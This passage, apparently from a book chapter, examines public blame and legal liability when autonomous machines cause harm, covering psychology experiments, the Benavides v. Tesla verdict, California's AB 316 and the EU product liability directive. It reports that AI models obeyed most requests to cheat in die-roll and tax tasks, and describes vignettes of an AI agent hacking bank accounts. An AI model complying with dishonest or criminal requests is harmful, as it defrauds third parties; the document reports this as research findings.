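*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a finding by Zhai and colleagues that people hold the human driver less responsible as a car becomes more automated, partly because the driver seems to have less control.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people also allow for a driver's reduced ability to react. (This is a different Beckers from the one who proposed definitions of harm and responsibility.) In their story, a car has driven itself successfully for a long time when it meets an unfamiliar situation and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes. In the five versions, each read by 50 people, the driver was paying full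 attention, looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants rated the distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points out of 100 lower than the attentive driver's and thought them less able to avoid the crash, yet held them about 10 points more responsible. It made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to do something else or had drifted off. Participants rated the car and its manufacturer far less responsible than the driver, and these ratings did not rise when the driver was less able to act.

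Beckers and colleagues see this as a mismatch because they think less ability to avoid a crash should mean less responsibility for it. That seems wrong for the driver who spends several minutes reading the news, because he had control earlier and gave it up, like the driver with epilepsy. Their objection is much stronger for the driver whose mind wanders, since nobody decides to let that happen and watching a machine that rarely needs help makes it more likely.

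Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people can blame a human more for a machine's mistake if the machine has a manual mode, even if nobody could have used it in time. Dinerstein (2024) describes their experiments in *The Illusion of Control*. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035, safer than human drivers, that swerves into traffic and severely injures two people. Half read that the car had no manual mode, and the other half read that it had one but the owner had chosen the automatic mode. Participants condemned the owner more if the car had a manual mode. They also considered the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. The results were similar for robotic surgery, the reading of X-rays and financial planning.

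In another experiment, with 454 Americans, the manual mode still increased blame when participants read that the machine was less likely to make a mistake than a human. This is hard to justify, because the safer mode was the careful choice. Yet most people want a manual mode, even when it adds 10 per cent to the cost. A manufacturer can therefore sell its customers a feature they like that also shifts some of the blame for a crash onto them. The stop button in the delivery company's office could shift blame onto the supervisor in the same way, which is one way a moral crumple zone could form.

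### What a robot knows, and how things turn out

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked whether people think a robot can know that it is causing harm. In their story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or does not. Many people suffer serious health problems if the season is dry, but nobody does if it is rainy. Each of 513 Americans read one of the twelve versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

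Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company. To check whether people meant this loosely, Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but participants did not favour these for the robot. Participants would therefore probably blame the delivery robot less than a robot that recognised the seated person and swerved anyway.

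The weather was beyond Jarvis's control, so the experiment also shows how far results affect judgements of the same decision. If a human or a company did not know about the pollution, participants blamed them more when people fell ill. The robot companies in Leeds and York are in a similar position, since neither knew about the gap in its robot's model. If the human or company did know, the outcome made no significant difference to blame. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare the two outcomes as Kneer and Machery's participants did.

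The effect was reversed for the robot, which participants blamed less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people are hurt, observers look for a human who is really responsible. But the reversal was only just statistically significant for the robot that knew about the pollution, and not quite significant for the robot that didn't, so other researchers need to repeat the study.

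Louis Longin and colleagues found a related pattern with an AI assistant that helps a human driver. According to PsyPost (2023), participants held the assistant more responsible when a crash was averted than when one happened, but the outcome did not similarly affect how responsible they held the human. Participants also consistently described the assistant as a tool. Longin speculated that people apply looser standards when assigning credit than when assigning blame.

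Observers sometimes blame robots more than humans for the same behavior. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants did so when a robot and a human gave the same moral advice. The average blame rating for recommending inaction was 5.3 for a robot and 3.4 for a human.

### Vague instructions

A person who uses an AI agent may give it only a goal and leave the method to it. Carro and Lagnado asked about 160 people to judge a story in which an AI agent hacks into bank accounts. They varied who had chosen what and measured blame from 0 to 100:

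| | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money and specifies hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, agent chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Agent chooses both the goal and hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime, but they blamed a human more harshly than an AI system for making that choice. In another version, an AI system told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. Participants rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI system's at about 25.

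Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. This reduced blame for the user but hardly changed blame for the AI agent. In one version, the developer discovered before release that the agent could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the security tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both. If that holds generally, a robot company that never tested for seated people could expect little leniency for its ignorance. But the comparison is confounded, because the user asked for the crime in the first version and only for money in the second.

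Blame also depended on how the story described the machine. When Carro and Lagnado divided the agent into an AI model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. A lawyer's diagram of a system could have a similar effect on a jury.

#### Asking for results without asking how

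Vague goals also affect what people ask machines to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 Americans watch ten die rolls on a screen. For each roll, participants earned as many cents as the number reported, whether or not the report was true. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program.

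| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by saying that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule has to tell the program to report a 6 when the die shows a 2, but someone who turns the dial doesn't have to mention lying.

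The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether they are given to a machine. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans. Across this task and a similar one about tax, humans obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, although they were paid to comply, while AI models obeyed about 60 to 95 per cent. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better in a game about a shared danger.

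Together, the hacking and die-roll experiments suggest that a person who gives a machine a vague goal can profit more from misconduct and be blamed less for it. However, the user in Carro and Lagnado's story meant no harm, and observers might be much less lenient towards someone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" and could guess what would follow.

### Mock juries

An American jury may have to divide fault for an injury into percentages, but it cannot assign any to an AI system, which is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the blame that jurors would have put on the machine. In the study, 199 Americans each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company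 that deployed the AI system and the system itself. About 36 per cent gave the system some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the total again.

Three participants gave identical answers about the manuscript at first, but then reassigned the system's 15 per cent in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
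|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The last one's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI system, 71 then gave a noticeably larger share of the blame to the victim, the user or both. Some of this increase was only arithmetic, as when a participant scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After adjusting for this, the victim's or user's share still rose in 26 of 95 judgements.

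Victims can lose money as a result. Suppose the manuscript's author lost $100,000 and the court deducts the author's share of the fault. The author receives $90,000 if 10 per cent at fault, but $75,000 if 25 per cent at fault. Nobody could tell from a real verdict that this had happened, because the jury would not have had the option of blaming the machine.

It is unclear whether people blame an AI system more if they see it as having a human-like mind. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that they do. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link, but they asked participants about the AI systems they use every day, not the one in the story.

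Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the result they want. Under one rule, a victim who bears at least half the fault receives nothing. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed a threshold of this kind after participants learned about it, although one participant cut the victim's share from 50 per cent to 49. Real juries may respond more strongly. They cite Best and Donohue's finding that juries are less likely to put more than half the fault on victims in states where doing so bars compensation. The states may differ in other ways, so this finding does not prove that the rule is the cause.

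#### Doctors who overrule an AI system

A human who only takes advice from a machine may be blamed for following or rejecting it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine judging a lawsuit over a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

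The 1,202 Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 if the AI system had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The system's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. When the system gave unusual advice, accepting it and rejecting it got equivalent ratings. This replicates the finding of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a study of 2,000 American adults. Legal scholars had expected unusual AI advice to be risky for doctors to follow.

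The new study also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians also gave their lowest rating to a doctor who rejected the system's advice to use the standard dose. An overseer who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to agree with the machine, at least when its advice is conventional.

### Predicting blame and deserving it

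These experiments are better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts. Most participants read a few paragraphs alone, whereas jurors hear witnesses and lawyers, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that real news reports can include upsetting details and that people's views depend on what commentators and community leaders tell them. The results may still help a lawyer anticipate which facts will matter, such as whether there was a stop button, but not how a particular jury would divide the fault.

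The results cannot show who deserves blame, because most participants could be mistaken. Stuart and Kneer say that people's willingness to blame robots does not settle whether robots are proper targets of blame. It is also unclear what participants mean by blame. Awad and colleagues point out that we can say a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes without thinking that anyone should be punished. They also found that participants rated a car and its manufacturer similarly, so some may have been blaming the company when they rated the car.

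Experiments can, however, show that people's judgements depend on something they would not defend as relevant. For example, few people would say that describing an AI agent as two components instead of one makes its user less blameworthy. By contrast, there is a serious argument for blaming a distracted driver more. Whether that argument is right depends on what the driver could have controlled and known, and a larger sample would not settle it. Similarly, if three seconds were too short for the delivery robot's supervisor to react, even a unanimous jury would be wrong to blame the supervisor for not pressing stop.

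## Who pays when a machine's choice injures someone?

A court cannot make a delivery robot pay damages, so the injured person has to sue a person or a company. They might argue that the deployer was careless, that the developer sold a defective product, or that the company is liable for its robot's actions as an employer is for its staff's. Gaps in the robot's model can strengthen or weaken their case, depending on the claim.

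### Negligence by the deployer

The injured person must prove that the deployer owed them a duty of care, that the deployer took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this caused the injury, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. The duty is easy to establish, because anyone who sends vehicles onto a pavement owes care to the people on it.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the judge Learned Hand expressed the test for reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is its burden, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. With the earlier figures of 20 swerves a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone, the company can expect about one injury a year. If an injury costs $50,000 and a test with a seated person costs $500, leaving out the test is careless.

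But the deployer didn't build the robot, so it can argue that a reasonable customer relies on the manufacturer's testing. A court may agree if the manual did not mention seated people and nobody had complained. The gap in the robot's model then helps the deployer, but only until an employee reports that a robot nearly ran into a busker sitting on the pavement.

The injured person can also base the claim on poor supervision instead of the model. Causation is then difficult to prove, because they must show that better supervision would more likely than not have prevented the injury. On the earlier assumptions, a supervisor has a 22 per cent chance of stopping the robot in time with eight screens, 44 per cent with four and 58 per cent with three. Only the last meets that standard. The claim therefore succeeds only if a reasonable company would have given each supervisor no more than three robots,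 and the company will say that nobody could run a delivery service that way.

### A defective product

The claim against the developer does not require carelessness. Under Florida law, for example, the injured person must prove that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the injury. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out two tests for a defective design:

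- Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a foreseeable way.
- Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

The gap in the model weakens the developer's case under both tests for a design defect. Nobody expects a delivery robot to treat a person as a bag, and a model with a category for seated people is an obvious alternative design. If the injured person argued instead that the robot should brake for anything unfamiliar, the developer could reply that it would then hit the dog whenever someone left a bag by a wall.

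Because the risk-utility test depends on which risks were foreseeable, it is closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests. But it does not require the injured person to identify who at the company should have thought of seated people, or when.

The main obstacle is proving a design defect. Florida requires expert evidence, and an expert who examines a learned policy will not find a line of code that makes the robot ignore people on the ground. The expert may have to stage the accident repeatedly with people in different postures, which is expensive for an injured person who has no access to the robot.

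### An employer's liability

An employer's liability for its employees' wrongs does not depend on how carefully it chose and trained them. If a human courier had cycled over the seated person, the company would be liable once the courier was shown to be careless.

The supervisor is an employee, so the deployer has to pay if the supervisor was careless. But failing to react within three seconds while watching eight screens is probably not careless. The robot is not an employee, and because it is not a legal person, it cannot commit a legal wrong that someone else could be liable for.

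This matters because an employer-style claim would suit the injured person well. A courier who honestly didn't realise that people sit on pavements would have no excuse. If courts held the robot to the standard of a careful courier, the contents of its model would be irrelevant.

In the nearest real case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and did not treat the chatbot as an employee. By the same reasoning, a delivery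 company's robot is part of how the company makes deliveries, so the company can't disown what the robot did. But a person with a physical injury would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most important trial so far about an injury involving a partly automated car arose from a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee dropped his phone while driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout, so it would not count as self-driving under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

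Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62, which overrode the limit but left the automatic steering on. He was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

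The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida listed the facts neither side disputed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour.

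In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot after a driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. He could cancel a strikeout by stopping and shifting the car into park and then back into drive, and he often did. He had already received one on that journey. Tesla recorded all this but did not seriously restrict his use of the system.

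#### What each side argued

The victims' side said Autopilot was defective in three ways. Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, although the manual told them to use automatic steering only on highways and other limited-access roads. Tesla did too little to make drivers pay attention. And the car neither braked nor sounded an alarm for obstacles it had detected. The victims' side also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

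McGee accepted that he had to watch the road but testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The victims' experts said that Autopilot had made him complacent. One of them, Alan Moore, proposed disabling automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts.

Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said no car on sale anywhere in 2019 would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator. Carmakers had designed automatic braking to react to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, because a car that braked for objects elsewhere would also brake for imaginary ones, and another vehicle might hit it from behind. The Tahoe was side-on and off the road. Tesla said the car had detected it only in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

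The Tesla's software therefore recognised the obstacle, but the part that controlled the brakes had no response to it. Unlike the delivery robot's developer, Tesla had deliberately left this response out. Like Uber in Tempe, it had a respectable reason, which was the danger of false alarms.

Under Florida law, juries judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge at the time of manufacture. Tesla said that more than 70 models on sale had driver-assistance systems, but only one, a Cadillac, restricted the system to particular roads, and only four used a camera to monitor the driver. This was a good answer to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the complaint about strikeouts, since a week's suspension needed no new technology. The Cadillac also showed that restricting the system by location was possible, though Tesla replied that the Cadillac was different because it let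 drivers take their hands off the wheel.

Causation was the weakest part of the victims' case. Moore agreed that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and drivers without Autopilot had crashed at the same junction. But in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a harm can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially, and that a jury should decide whether Autopilot had contributed substantially to this one.

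#### How 33 per cent became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensation for both victims at about $129 million. Tesla's motion attributes $70 million of that to Angulo, which leaves about $59 million for Benavides's side. Tesla owed a third of the compensation, but the jury imposed the punitive damages on Tesla alone, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them.

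| | Full amount | Payable by Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Angulo | $70m | $23.1m |
| Compensation for Benavides's side | $59m | $19.47m |
| Total compensation | $129m | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages | $200m | $200m |
| Total | – | $242.57m |

McGee's share of the compensation would have been about $86 million, but he was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. More than four fifths of what Tesla owes is therefore punitive damages. If the jury had assigned Tesla the same share of responsibility but no punitive damages, Tesla would have owed less than the $60 million settlement that, according to Electrek (2026), it had turned down before the trial.

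The outcome also depended heavily on who was hurt. Most people who have died in crashes involving Autopilot were driving. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver found 67 per cent at fault would receive nothing in most American states. If McGee had injured only himself, Tesla would probably have paid nothing, even with the same defect and the same division of fault.

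#### The appeal

On 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to cancel the judgment or at least apply a Florida cap that limits punitive damages to three times compensation. The cap would reduce the award only if the court calculated it from Tesla's $42.57 million share of the compensation. It would then limit punitive damages to about $128 million and cut the total to about $170 million. If the court used the full $129 million in compensation, the cap would be $387 million, well above the punitive damages the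 jury awarded.

The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported that Tesla was again urging the court to vacate the judgment, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash. The appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

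The court could uphold the finding of liability but strike the punitive damages, which would leave Tesla with $42.57 million to pay. Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for conduct as bad as manslaughter, and in 2025 a state appeals court ruled them out in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on what Tesla calls a materially identical record. Striking them would not change the more important point for other developers, that a driver's obvious carelessness does not automatically excuse the maker of a system that made carelessness more likely.

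### California's ban on blaming the AI

Tesla blamed a human, but a company whose machine has no driver might prefer to blame the machine. California has barred this defence since January 2026 under a law known as AB 316. Under the law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

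The law does not make anyone liable by itself. The injured person must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the pavement accident happened in California, the law would affect the deployer's arguments as follows:

| Argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The robot decided to swerve, so the company is not responsible | No |
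| The person would have suffered the same injury if the robot had braked | Yes |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the robot would not recognise a seated person | Yes |
| The developer should have tested the robot properly | Yes |
| The injured person was partly to blame for sitting there | Yes |

The exceptions are meant to keep claimants from winning cases in which the defendant did nothing wrong. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. A company could then be unable to show, for example, that a user had deliberately misled its system. The final text largely addresses this concern by protecting evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

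The California Senate Rules Committee found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with the defence that the law forbids, so the law mostly blocks an argument that courts would probably have rejected anyway. It does not close the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because a defendant can still use Matthias's argument to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. As with moral blame, whether that claim works depends on how broadly the court describes the harm.

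### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new product liability directive goes further, because it changes what an injured person has to prove. It covers only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, so the 1985 directive will govern any product claim over the Tallinn crash. The two sets of rules will operate side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

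Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive covers software however it is delivered, including as an online service, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The injured person could therefore sue the company that wrote the robot's software even if another company built the robot. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable for it.

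Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. They have three years to claim from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

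A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts will also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. If the delivery robot learned to save time by driving close to walls, the developer could not excuse this behavior merely by showing that it began after the robot left the factory.

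#### Presumptions that help the claimant

A person who was sitting on the pavement cannot know what was in the robot's model. Under the directive, they can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence if they present enough facts to make their claim plausible. If the developer does not, the court presumes the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. The delivery robot's developer might argue that the robot did not malfunction, because it carried out its software's instructions exactly.

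Another presumption fits the case better. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its connection to the injury, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the connection is likely. The injured person could point out that the robot steered into somebody in plain view, without having to explain its learned policy. The developer would then have to prove that the robot was safe or that something else caused the injury.

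The Tesla case shows the value of compulsory disclosure. Electrek reports that an independent researcher recovered crash data after Tesla had told the victims' side that it did not exist, and that the judge penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Most claimants could not find or afford such a researcher.

#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance or on its competitors having missed the problem too. The developer of the delivery robot could not meet this standard, because a simple test with a seated volunteer would have revealed the defect.

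The defence is more promising for the accident in which a robot hits someone lying flat on a new kind of electric board. If such boards did not exist when the robot went on sale, no test could have included one. However, under the directive, knowledge that becomes available while the product remains under the manufacturer's control also counts. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply software updates. The defence might therefore work in the first week but not six months later, after the boards had become common. This result is close to the moral judgement about the two accidents, which is unusual for a rule of strict liability.

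A related defence is that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. The manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

Member states may also remove the defence of undiscoverable defects. They can keep existing rules that do so, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of products if these serve the public interest and are proportionate. Finland and Luxembourg held manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects under the old directive. The same accident could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Estonia.

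#### Late laws and a missing directive

Parliaments have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some will miss the date. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Matheson reported the same day that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. In late October, Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage.

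The delay matters because an individual generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, the injured person might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for its delay, so taxpayers could pay for an injury caused by a robot.

The directive also does little for someone whose complaint is about the company that deployed the robot. If the robot had no defect but the company used it carelessly, by giving each supervisor too many screens to watch, the injured person has to prove negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's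 fault caused the system's behavior. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over reviving the withdrawn rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. Italy has gone ahead alone, and since 30 September 2026 people harmed by AI systems there have had access to compulsory disclosure, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and direct claims against liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

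Britain is considering a change like the EU's. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under strict liability. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### Which rule makes companies look for gaps?

A developer can choose how hard to search for gaps in its model, and the law affects that choice by determining which injuries the developer pays for.

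The best argument for strict liability is that companies know much more than courts about which tests are worth running. Suppose an unusual test costs $40,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a gap in the system's model that would otherwise cause $1 million of injuries. Under strict liability, the company pays for all these injuries, so the test saves it $100,000 on average and is worth running. Under negligence, the company pays only if an injured person can prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test. If they have a one in five chance of proving this, the test saves the company only $20,000 on average, so it has a financial reason to skip it.

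A negligence rule can discourage a company from looking for risks. An engineer who writes a memo about the risk to seated people has created evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Courts reduce this problem by asking what the company should have known, but it is still easier to prove that a company knew of a risk when there is a memo than to prove that it should have known. Under strict liability, the memo doesn't affect compensation, although an American jury might award punitive damages because of it.

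The case for a negligence rule is strongest when a machine is safer than the people it replaces. Suppose a city's bicycle couriers injure ten people a year, four of them through carelessness, while robots doing the same work would injure five. If couriers pay only for injuries caused by carelessness, but strict liability makes the robot company pay for every injury, the couriers compensate four people and the company five, even though the robots injure half as many. If the higher damages keep the robots off the streets, strict liability has made the city more dangerous.

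The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* makes a similar argument on Tesla's behalf. It says the victims' side claimed that this car needed road restrictions and driver cameras because it had Autopilot, not that every car needed them. Tesla might therefore have reduced its risk of being sued by leaving out driver assistance. The Chamber calls such large verdicts an "innovation tax" and warns that jurors judge old designs by what has since become normal. An association of claimants' lawyers answers that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

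The Chamber's argument is stronger against the size of the punitive damages than against liability. A company that adds a feature should pay for the dangers the feature creates, and the jury could reasonably have found that Autopilot created one by encouraging McGee to look away. Paying 33 per cent of the compensation for that is fairly modest. It is harder to see how a company can plan for another $200 million in punitive damages.

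Strict liability seems the better rule for gaps in a machine's model, because the injured person can't easily find out which tests the developer left out. The problem of the safer robot is real, but legislators could address it in other ways, such as making courier companies pay for all the injuries they cause too, or capping what robot companies pay without reducing it to nothing. Strict liability is least useful for gaps that no affordable search would have revealed, because it makes the company pay without making anyone safer. Even then, the person with the broken leg gets compensation, and the company can spread the cost over millions of deliveries.

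Under either rule, a private settlement can keep other developers from learning about a gap. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot cases after the Benavides verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another just before a jury could hear it. The injured people may have benefited from these settlements, but a rival carmaker with the same fault in its software would learn much more from a trial.

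## Can anyone be punished for a machine's choice?

The person whose leg the robot broke can recover damages without showing that anybody meant harm, and sometimes without showing that anybody was careless. But to convict someone of most serious crimes, a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant did something the law forbids and had a guilty state of mind at the time. The robot chose to swerve, but a robot cannot have a guilty mind, and the humans had made their own decisions weeks or months earlier.

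Prosecutors can sometimes charge a decision made before the moment of harm. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that a man who chose to drive knowing he was prone to epileptic seizures could be guilty over the deaths of four children his car hit during a seizure. Decina made that decision alone. The release of the delivery robot is a harder case because dozens of people may have contributed to it, and perhaps none of them knew that the robot could not recognise someone sitting down.

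### Intent, recklessness and criminal negligence

Nobody at the company wanted an injury, so a charge that requires intent would fail. A charge of knowingly causing harm would probably fail too. Under the Model Penal Code, a person causes a result knowingly if they are practically certain that it will follow. Anyone who runs a large enough fleet is practically certain that it will eventually hurt somebody, but the same is true of bus companies, and prosecutors do not treat them as knowingly injuring their passengers.

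Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. An engineer who noticed the missing category and kept quiet to meet a deadline could be reckless, but one who never thought about seated people would not be, because the disregard must be conscious. The risk must also be unjustifiable, so it would be hard to prosecute a company with a safety record like Waymo's just for running its fleet.

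Criminal negligence covers risks that the defendant should have noticed but did not. An engineer who never thought about seated people fits that description, but the failure must also be gross, which is a higher standard than a civil court applies. Leaving out a $500 test may be careless under Learned Hand's formula without being criminal. The Model Penal Code makes it a crime to kill someone negligently, but negligently injuring someone is assault only if the defendant used a deadly weapon. A jury that had to acquit the engineer over a broken leg might therefore convict if the victim had died.

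The supervisor failed to act, and criminal law punishes that only if the person had a legal duty to act and was able to. The job probably creates the duty, but someone with three seconds to respond and eight screens to watch probably could not have carried it out. A supervisor who was watching a film would have a much weaker excuse, because they would have known they had stopped doing the job.

### The prosecutions after Tempe

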